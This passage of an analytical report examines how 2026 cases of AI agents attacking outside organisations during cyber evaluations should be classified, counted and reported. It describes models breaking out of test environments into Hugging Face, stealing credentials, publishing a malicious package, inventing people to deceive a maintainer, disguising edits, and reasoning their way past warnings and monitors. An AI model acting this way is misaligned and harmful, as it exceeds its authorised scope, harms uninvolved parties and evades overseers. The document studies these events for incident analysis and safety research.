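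The good-faith exclusion should not apply here, because the freight company owned the server and had not requested a test. The developer could argue otherwise, because CISA's explanation refers at one point to the owner of the system "through which the incident was caused". That could mean the test network, whose operator did request the test. But in CISA's cloud example, the customer suffered because it relied on the tested system. The freight company had no connection to the test network, and the model broke into a different system. If the exclusion extended that far, any two companies could remove a third party's duty to report by agreeing to a test.

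In practice, the freight company may also never notice the intrusion, and its 72 hours start only when it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. The developer has the logs, but none of the duties in the table requires it to tell the freight company. If the developer reports to California, SB 53 allows officials to forward the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention victims. California's public records law doesn't give the freight company access to the report either.

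### Do reporting duties discourage testing?

The case against broad reporting duties is that they could discourage testing, which is how developers discover dangerous behaviour. If every discovery could lead to a report, and perhaps an investigation, a developer that tests more exposes itself to more trouble than one that tests less. Developers could then run fewer or milder tests, and regulators would know less.

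CISA proposed excluding lawful government operations, such as searches under a warrant, from reporting. It thought that companies might be less willing to work with law enforcement if cooperation could create new reporting duties, and that reports on such operations would reveal nothing about adversaries' methods. Both reasons also apply to a routine penetration test. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies* lists an exemption for events carried out in good faith at a company's request alongside a very broad set of reportable effects. Without some exemption, a company might have to report to CISA when its own testers caused one of those effects.

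The argument is weaker for SB 53. California's reporting form requires only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The reports are confidential, so developers have less to fear from publicity. Few findings would qualify anyway, because the thresholds are so high.

An exception for testing gives developers a reason to classify real incidents as tests. Suppose an employee notices that a model has been deceiving its monitors during ordinary work. A manager who remembers that the safety team was "looking into deception" that month might classify the episode as part of an evaluation, without anyone lying outright. The developer holds the logs, decides what the evaluation was for and applies the exception itself. If it decides not to report the episode, officials have no report to check.

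SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the manager's statement might qualify. New York's fines are also small for the companies concerned. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine for a first failure to report is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

Requiring permission before a test begins would prevent the crudest attempts to relabel ordinary work as a test afterwards. CISA's proposal requires this for bug bounties, and the EU's written plan for real-world tests has a similar effect. California and New York could require a dated description of what each evaluation is meant to elicit. This would make such relabelling harder, and careful testers already write these descriptions.

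A dated plan would not have helped the freight company, because the test that affected it was genuine. In such cases, the better rule exempts effects confined to parties who agreed to the test and requires a report when serious effects reach anyone else. Article 60 of the AI Act comes closest to this rule, while CISA's treatment of the cloud customer takes the opposite approach. The rule would still discourage some tests, mainly those run close to live systems without good barriers, but some of those should be harder to run.

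It is too early to tell which effect is larger. From January 2027, California must publish anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents, and New York's equivalent requirement starts a year later. Neither state's summaries have to include events that developers decided were only tests, so a low total could mean that little went wrong or that developers used the exception freely.

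## Tests that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test attacked several real organisations that had not agreed to take part. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Models from four developers compromised outside organisations during tests built by Irregular, an Israeli company that assesses AI models' hacking abilities before release. A configuration mistake had left Irregular's test machines connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access, and they tried to deceive a maintainer of a real open-source project.

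In each case, the testers had permission to run a hacking test on their own systems, but nobody had permission to attack the outsiders. These cases are the hardest to classify as either attacks or exercises, because each was an exercise for the testers and also an attack on the outsiders.

### Hugging Face's unknown intruder

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion into the company's production infrastructure by an autonomous AI agent system. The company found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents used, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. In both cases it assumed a hostile operator, and Axios' *Hugging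 Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also referred to "the attacker".

OpenAI first thought that it might be one of the victims. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same event:

- On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research environment. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation but saw no link to Hugging Face.
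- On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and warned Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials after its own intrusion. The same outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server, had also turned up in its investigation.
- On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This refers to an alert on 19 July about later activity on OpenAI's own systems, not the intrusion itself, which had ended six days earlier and which Hugging Face had disclosed publicly three days earlier. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI identified the intruder.

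OpenAI had authorised a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, with enough network access to install software packages. Most of them used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's program on the cloud service Modal and stored files in somebody's account at a company OpenAI calls "Organization 1".

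OpenAI could have intervened earlier. On 27 June its staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, and took the service offline. Cyber evaluations resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call advice, but suspicious activity probably looks less alarming once staff know it comes from a hacking test.

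### How the label changed

The announcement of 21 July reclassified an intrusion by an unknown agent as a "security incident during model evaluation". It revealed who had run the agents and why, but did not change the account of which machines they had entered or what they had copied.

Hugging Face had written that AI-driven offensive tooling was "no longer theoretical" and that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been predicting. The event still shows that AI agents can carry out a long intrusion at a real company, but it is no longer evidence that criminals are running such agents. Anyone who cites the post of 16 July for that claim is relying on an identification of the attacker that has since been superseded.

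According to OpenAI's announcement, the models were trying to obtain the benchmark's solutions. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's postmortem, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace secrets.

OpenAI revised its description of the models' behavior in August. In July it had called them "hyperfocused" on the test, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

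The model-evaluation organisation METR and the safety research group Redwood Research published an independent 91-page analysis on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the intrusion itself but not the earlier warnings or the response. For those, readers depend mainly on OpenAI's account and on the outside advisers it engaged, such as the security company CrowdStrike.

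Even a careful first report may need changes like these. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that the real failure would be to change claims silently, and that a dated correction preserves what each organisation knew at the time. OpenAI's announcement page follows this practice, placing later updates above the original text.

Database editors also need to avoid recording Hugging Face's intruder and OpenAI's escaped test as two events, since they were the same breach. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in its monitor from before OpenAI came forward on 21 July, justifies its label by describing the breach as a direct harm to property and organisational assets. That reason holds regardless of who ran the agents. The AI Incident Database's admission rules would also give the same result before and after OpenAI's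 disclosure, because they do not depend on permission or purpose.

ATLAS's categories fit this case less well. Hugging Face was a real victim, so "incident" suits the case better than "exercise". But an agent trying to pass a benchmark is probably not the threat actor that the "realized" grade requires. Raising a technique's grade based on this case alone would wrongly suggest that a hostile group had adopted the technique.

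### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar, and it reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

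The authorised task in each case was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the model could search. These were the consequences:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Four runs did this, extracting credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data.
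- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry for the programming language Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

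The two organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by 30 July had not noticed the attacks. They found out only because Anthropic reviewed old records after another company's accident.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic describes in a later assessment. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of evaluations, training and other work, and found no further case of similar severity. The assessment adds that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company that was affected because of its name.

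### Did the models think it was a test?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Its models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. Chan (2026) led his Associated Press report, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, with the blunter word "hacked".

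Anthropic later withdrew part of its explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said it believed. To test those statements, its researchers restarted models from points in the original transcripts, after changing the evidence in front of them:

- With clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
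- Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and had assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- The internal model, which had stopped by itself in July's account, continued the attack in most of the reruns.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also found weak evidence in the models' internal activity that some of Mythos 5's statements expressed more confidence than its internal state did.

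These findings weaken one version of the "only a test" defence, which says that a model that mistakes a real company for part of the test has made an honest mistake. That may be roughly right for a model that stops when it learns the company is real, but it doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which had identified the company as real. An honest mistake also wouldn't change the company's position, just as a business has still been broken into if a human tester entered it after mistyping an address.

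### The other developers in Irregular's tests

Three more developers had similar cases. The table covers all four because their accounts differ in what they describe and how they became public.

| Developer | Outside parties reached | How the model's attack ended | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, plus third parties in the January case | The internal model stopped on its own; Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real target | Own disclosure on 30 July, with the fourth case added later |
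| OpenAI | One website | Not described | Own disclosure on 4 August |
| Meta | One company | Not described | Own disclosure in August |
| Google | Three companies | Google says the model stopped each time | Press report on 18 September |

Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 4 August post that the model had exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, and had found and used credentials for that site. Meta gave fewer details. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that, according to Meta, its case involved neither an escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) nor a sophisticated attack.

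The Google incident happened in May, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* summarises what Google told *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story. In one run, Google's Gemini model cracked a password at a real company that shared its fictional target's name. In two other runs, it found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model thought the sites were within the scope of its test, and that Google had made sure the three companies knew.

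Google did not call the hacks misalignment, because the model stopped once it identified the systems as real. Google also did not think the public needed to know, because the hacks had not harmed the companies. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives another reason, that Google's safety checks had worked as intended.

Neither argument is convincing. The model stopped only after it had entered protected systems. Anthropic's internal model also stopped, but reruns suggested that this was luck, and Google would need similar reruns to show that its model stops reliably. The argument about harm fails because the AI Incident Database treats actual unauthorised access as enough for an incident. Most people would agree if a stranger entered their office without permission, even if he took nothing. Google's statements support the narrower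 claim that the consequences were limited.

Irregular told all the affected developers in late July. Because of the delay, someone who counted cases in August would have found three developers, with no way of knowing about the fourth.

### The dispute over Irregular's count

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. It argues that the developers' disclosures all refer to one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario and "are not materially separate incidents". It gives no total, and says the attempts on the real company occurred in "a handful of cases".

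The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collects the objections to Irregular's post. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also found that the post gives three different explanations for the matching name: a human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the possibility that new domains appear after a test has been designed. Irregular does not say which one applied. Its proposal to keep rechecking names would directly solve only the last problem.

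Woodward is right about the count. If a faulty batch of brakes causes five car crashes, investigators may look for one cause, but an insurer has five crashes to deal with. The developers' disclosures allow a rough tally of the compromises in Irregular's tests:

| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Underlying fault, according to Irregular | 1 |
| Developers whose models attacked outsiders | 4 |
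| Organisations compromised, counted separately for each developer | At least 9 |
| Test runs involved | At least 12 |

The third total adds Anthropic's three organisations from July, at least one from January, Google's three, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. It could count the same victim more than once, because Irregular says several customers' models attacked the same domain. The fourth total adds Anthropic's seven runs, Google's three, and at least one for each of the others. These figures leave out most of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package.

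Irregular's "single evaluation scenario" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three July incidents. The phrase fits the incident involving the company with the shared name, but it does not obviously fit the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets, neither of which Irregular's post discusses in any detail. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) also puts the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases into one entry, though it calls them "incidents". Grouping them is a sensible way to organise the press coverage, but they were not a single compromise.

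Irregular's reassurance that it has "no evidence of a customer's systems being breached" is similarly narrow. Its customers are the AI developers, not the companies that the models attacked, and Anthropic had already reported stolen credentials at one of those companies.

Some of the criticism of Irregular goes too far. Its post states twice that the affected third parties had been notified, though without dates or numbers, yet The Record writes that Irregular did not say whether they knew. Irregular also reasonably points out that hacking tests fill the logs with attack activity, so ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was unsympathetic, saying that separating permitted hacking from the rest is "essentially the job".

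The argument about severity was also about labels. In a statement that Semafor quotes, Irregular stressed that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The Record had earlier contrasted this wording with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went to publish its package. Both descriptions may be accurate, because an attack can be persistent without being sophisticated. But a company that is easy to break into because of weak passwords is still a victim.

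### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for hacking exercises. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

According to OpenAI's post of 4 August, the instructions identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. Permission to download a tool is plainly not permission to attack the website that hosts it. But although AISI knew what limits it intended, the agents could not be restrained by limits that were missing from their instructions.

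Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence of actions, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

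AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, declared a security incident and stopped the runs within about an hour of discovery. AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August and had published its account by 4 August. The Record cited AISI as a contrast to Irregular because AISI named the models and counted the actions.

AISI chose the label "unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing" and emphasised that no agent had escaped from its test environment, which is correct because the route to the internet was open. The technical report is more direct about the targets, describing them as "in practice, real people and organisations" in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

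AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, though it acknowledged that some had limited effects. The attempt on the open-source project still qualifies as a near harm under the AI Incident Database's rules, because a person outside the tested system prevented the damage. The 19 actions do not amount to 19 incidents, because they cluster into a few connected behaviours, as AISI points out, and some endangered nobody. In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to make a server reachable from the internet, but the attempt failed and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

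### Can it be a real attack and still "only a test"?

One view is that the label should depend on the affected party's position. Hugging Face dealt with stolen credentials and compromised machines, and would have done much the same work if a criminal had run the agents. It correctly called the event an intrusion before it knew anything about the operator, and had no reason to withdraw the word when it learned that OpenAI had been running a test.

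A party's "position" has to mean what happened to it, since its own impression can be wrong. The organisations in Anthropic's July cases were unaware of anything until Anthropic contacted them, but they still suffered incidents under the decision procedure set out earlier.

OpenAI wrote that the conditions in the AISI and Irregular tests "did not reflect ordinary deployment". The testers had told the models to hack something and had removed filters that the public versions have. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic also found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three July incidents, and that those in its coding product would have blocked two. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat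 the environment as simulated.

Both views can be correct, because the first classifies the event and the second limits what can be concluded from it. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, but that intrusion does not show that a customer who asks the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol to tidy a spreadsheet will cause another.

OpenAI wrote in July that the incident implied that capabilities measured in tests "do apply in real-world settings", and in August that the test settings were unlike its production environments. These statements are compatible if the first is about what the models can do and the second is about what the released products are likely to do. But it would be inconsistent for a company to present an event as proof of its models' real-world ability and then treat it as artificial when discussing harm.

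Agents sometimes misbehaved without being told to attack anything. OpenAI's technical report describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the linked documents, so it tried to compromise an internal service to get them. Five days later, another agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token while searching for a missing file of protein data. Neither agent had a hacking task. Because these were training runs, they are not evidence about released products, but they show that offensive goals explain less of the behavior than the developers' disclaimers suggest. Some agents at AISI also misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

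Outsiders are exposed to models during testing as well as in ordinary use. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, and developers run many more tests of their own. A model being tested with its filters off may be more dangerous to a company on the internet than the version on sale. AISI concluded that harm can come from capable agents in internal research as well as from misuse of public models.

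Describing an incident as "only a test" is a reasonable way to warn against generalising from it, but it doesn't justify a failure to record, count or disclose the incident. Google's silence until September is the clearest example of the phrase being misused in this way.

How far the cases generalise across the industry is less certain. After the first two announcements, Lowenstein Sandler judged in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. More developers have disclosed cases since, but those from the four developers that Irregular tested are not independent of one another, because they share a testing company and a fault. The cases from OpenAI's internal evaluations and AISI's ranges arose in separate settings. Engadget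 also reports that OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had hacked RubyGems, a packaging service for Ruby programmers, in May.

Most of the evidence still comes from the organisations that ran the tests. METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. AISI also plans a METR review, but the two organisations were still working out its scope when AISI published its report.

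## What exercises and incidents each show about risk

An exercise can estimate how often an attack works under conditions the testers chose. An incident record shows that something happened at least once outside those conditions, but usually not how many attempts failed. If the tester in the email-assistant example sends the same message a hundred times and the assistant obeys it thirty times, the company has learned a success rate for that message, that assistant and those settings. If the thief steals one tax return, the company has learned that the theft is possible in ordinary use, but not how many attempts he needed.

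### From attempts to records

A simple equation connects the two kinds of evidence:

**recorded incidents = attempts × success rate in the field × share reported**

In a hypothetical example, thieves send 10,000 malicious emails to users of an assistant, and 2% of the emails work, causing 200 thefts. A public database records only 10% of the thefts, or 20. A red team attacks the same assistant and succeeds in 30% of its attempts.

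Applying the red team's rate to the thieves' emails would predict 3,000 thefts, fifteen times the true number, while treating the database as a complete count would give 20, a tenth of the true number. The two estimates differ by a factor of 150, although neither the red team's rate nor the database contains an error.

Incident records alone aren't enough to calculate how often attacks succeed. Twenty records of attacks on an AI assistant could come from 1,000 attempts, if 20% succeeded and victims reported 10% of those, or from 100,000 attempts, if only 20 succeeded and victims reported them all. The assistant is badly defended in the first case but resists 99.98% of attacks in the second.

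Testers often do better than criminals because they know the product and nobody is trying to stop them. Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network, is an extreme example. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A criminal attacking a real company should expect a lower success rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the simulated network had no security staff watching it and no real users, that AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

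However, a model may be able to exceed the success rate it achieved in an exercise. AISI pointed out that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve on the results it measured.

The equation also simplifies what databases count by allowing at most one record for each success and none for failures. The AI Incident Database also includes near harms, and it can combine many actions into one record. For example, its *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page combines the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests into one record.

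### Adding exercises and incidents together

Suppose that an analyst puts both kinds of evidence into one annual total. These numbers are hypothetical too:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 15 |
| Published exercises | 10 | 45 |
| Pooled total | 30 | 60 |

The pooled total doubles while recorded incidents fall by a quarter. A newspaper could accurately report that "AI security cases" had doubled, and most readers would conclude that criminals had become more active, even though only the amount of testing had grown.

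This mistake is easy to make with some public data. OECD's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) is a monitor entry about complaints that the model had not cited mathematicians sufficiently and warnings about its hacking abilities. It appears under the joint heading "incident or hazard", so anyone who counts entries without checking how the monitor classified each one could add a warning to a total of attacks.

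Excluding exercises doesn't fully correct the trend line, because the share of incidents that gets reported can also change. If that share rose from 10% to 20% in the first example, the database would have 40 records instead of 20 with the same number of thefts. Something similar happened in mid-2026, when OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its old transcripts. A chart by disclosure date would show a burst of cases from July onwards, but one of Anthropic's cases dates from January and others from April or later. Plotting incidents by the date they happened removes this artificial burst, but still omits incidents nobody has searched for.

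### Six runs in 141,006, and ten in 122

Anthropic's first search of its records found six runs out of 141,006 (about 0.004%) in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Ten of AISI's 122 runs (about 8%) included unsanctioned actions, nearly 2,000 times the rate. Nine of those ten runs used Anthropic's own Mythos 5, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's models behave better than the ones AISI tested.

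The two fractions count different things:

| | Anthropic's search | AISI's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the total | Cyber evaluations in which Claude could have obtained internet access | One challenge, run on two simulated networks |
| What counted | Unauthorised access to a real organisation | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet |
| Internet access | Accidental, and the prompt denied it existed | Deliberate, so that agents could download tools |
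| Models | Anthropic's | Seven, including Mythos 5 (43 runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (35 runs) |

AISI's standard for counting a run was much lower. The most serious attempts in its ten runs failed, so counting only successful break-ins would reduce that number, perhaps to zero. Anthropic's larger total, by contrast, can include runs in which Claude solved the puzzle as intended and never looked beyond the test network.

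Models seem more likely to leave the test network when they are stuck. In two of the incidents Anthropic described in July, Claude turned to the internet after having trouble reaching its fictional target. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. A fairer comparison would use only the runs in which a model was online and had run out of permitted options. Anthropic's post doesn't give that number, and AISI's refers only to "a number of runs".

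Anthropic found the seventh run later, outside the transcripts it first searched, so adding it would not make the rate 7 out of 141,006. Dividing all seven runs by the 481 million transcripts of the wider search gives a rate of about one in 69 million. Most of the decrease comes from adding transcripts of training and other work in which a break-in was never likely, while the models' behaviour is the same in each calculation.

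The runs also aren't independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved attacks on the same company in the same scenario, so one unlucky choice of name produced two-thirds of the count. At AISI, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

AISI's 8% also depends on which models it ran most. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 combined runs. Sol's rate is very uncertain. Even if the runs had been independent, its 95% confidence interval would stretch from about 0.1% to 15%.

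### The supply-chain simulation

An incident can show testers what to measure. Mythos 5's attempt on a real open-source project in July was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the intended victim will later install. AISI then built a simulation to find out how often models would try this. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe how it worked:

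1. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations were likely to produce the behaviour.
2. In each scenario, the tested model had to break into a named target on a simulated network. It usually began with a summary of its supposed earlier work, all of which had failed. One summary listed about twenty dead ends in an attempt to read a protected file.
3. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In fact another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the result of every command and played any people the tested model contacted.
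4. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off.
5. They recorded how far each run went, from researching an outside project to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

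The article describes these runs as completed attacks, but a run reached the last stage when the model tried to deliver the code, even if the simulated maintainer then blocked it. The 29.2% is therefore the rate at which Astra attempted attacks, and in the equation it helps determine the number of attempts, not the success rate. Forecasting real victims would also require estimates of how often agents end up in such situations, how often the filters are off, and how often a real maintainer would accept the code. In the one real case at AISI, the maintainer refused the code.

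When an unfiltered Astra had already failed at a difficult hacking task and appeared to have open internet access, it attacked uninvolved software projects in 29.2% of runs, between four and five times as often as Sol. AISI chose scenarios likely to produce this behaviour, so the rate doesn't apply to hacking tests in general, or to everyday uses such as writing a letter. Within these scenarios the true rate may be higher, because some runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account.

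Exercises are especially useful for measuring the effect of changing one condition. Astra reached the last stage in 26 of 50 runs of the ten scenarios that had provoked it most in early testing. The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number fell to 4 of 49. An incident record could suggest that vague instructions contributed to an attack, as AISI's own report did, but it couldn't show how much difference a clearer sentence would have made.

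The same ten scenarios also had a gap: nobody in the simulation could refuse a request. Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

### The same models in different tests

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report results from AISI's simulation for eight models. Astra's rate was 32% and Sol's 7%, close to the earlier figures. Anthropic separately built a hacking task based on its own incidents, with no solution inside the permitted limits. Putting these beside AISI's live runs shows how much the rate depends on the test:

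| Model | AISI's live runs: any unsanctioned action | AISI's simulation: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic's replication: harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 21% | 60% | About 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 1% | About 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.3% | About 30% |

Mythos 5 is the worst in every column, but the results for the other models differ greatly between tests. AISI's simulation alone would suggest that Mythos 5.1 had almost stopped attacking outsiders, while Anthropic found that it still took harmful actions "at concerning rates".

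Even the ranking of two models can change from one test to another. OpenAI reports that in its own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts from a simulation of 54,218 tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings, because a model can behave better in everyday programming and still behave worse after twenty failed attempts at a hacking puzzle. A company choosing between the two models should give more weight to the test that resembles its own work.

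### When a model recognises the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. If it thinks the people and websites around it are fake, it may attack more freely than it would in reality, and the test will overestimate the danger. The test can also underestimate the danger, because a model may restrain itself when it thinks the testers want to see whether it behaves well. Järviniemi and colleagues measured both suspicions by searching for them in the models' written reasoning.

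Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. Some of the difference between Astra and Sol may therefore come from Astra being better at detecting the simulation. But Astra's reasoning was not always sound. Souly and colleagues found that it wrote that a file's digital fingerprint must be fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, although the fingerprint did have 64.

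The exercise could instead understate the risk from Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it respects its operators' intentions) in only 2% of its runs. The later Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, raised this possibility much more often. The fall in the attack rate from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both, and the researchers couldn't separate the two.

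Järviniemi and colleagues tested Mythos 5 itself more directly. They went back to the moment in the July incident when the model was about to submit malicious code, edited its summary of earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let it continue with simulated tools. With 16 such edits, it carried on attacking in every sample, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated is therefore a poor explanation for its behaviour.

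The experiment was limited by being a simulation itself. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of this part because it identified the environment as artificial too often for them to trust the results.

### Victims who don't report

An attack counts toward the "share reported" in the equation only if the victim notices it and discloses it, and somebody then enters it in a database. If half of all victims noticed, 40% of those disclosed the attack, and half the disclosures reached a database, the share reported would be 10%, as in the hypothetical example.

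Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had made contact with by the end of July had noticed anything. Two cases are too few to estimate how often victims notice an intrusion, and they may not be typical, since Hugging Face did detect its own intruder. But Anthropic's method can find victims who don't report, because it starts from the attacker's logs instead of waiting for complaints. Developers could use the same method and publish how many of the organisations their agents accessed had already detected the intrusion.

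Criminals don't publish their logs, so their attacks are probably less well reported than accidents at AI companies. The missing attacks are also unlikely to be a random sample. A victim will almost certainly notice when a service stops working, but may not notice that data was copied, because the original is still there. A database may therefore contain too few attacks overall and too high a proportion of easily noticed ones.

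### Testers who publish their successes

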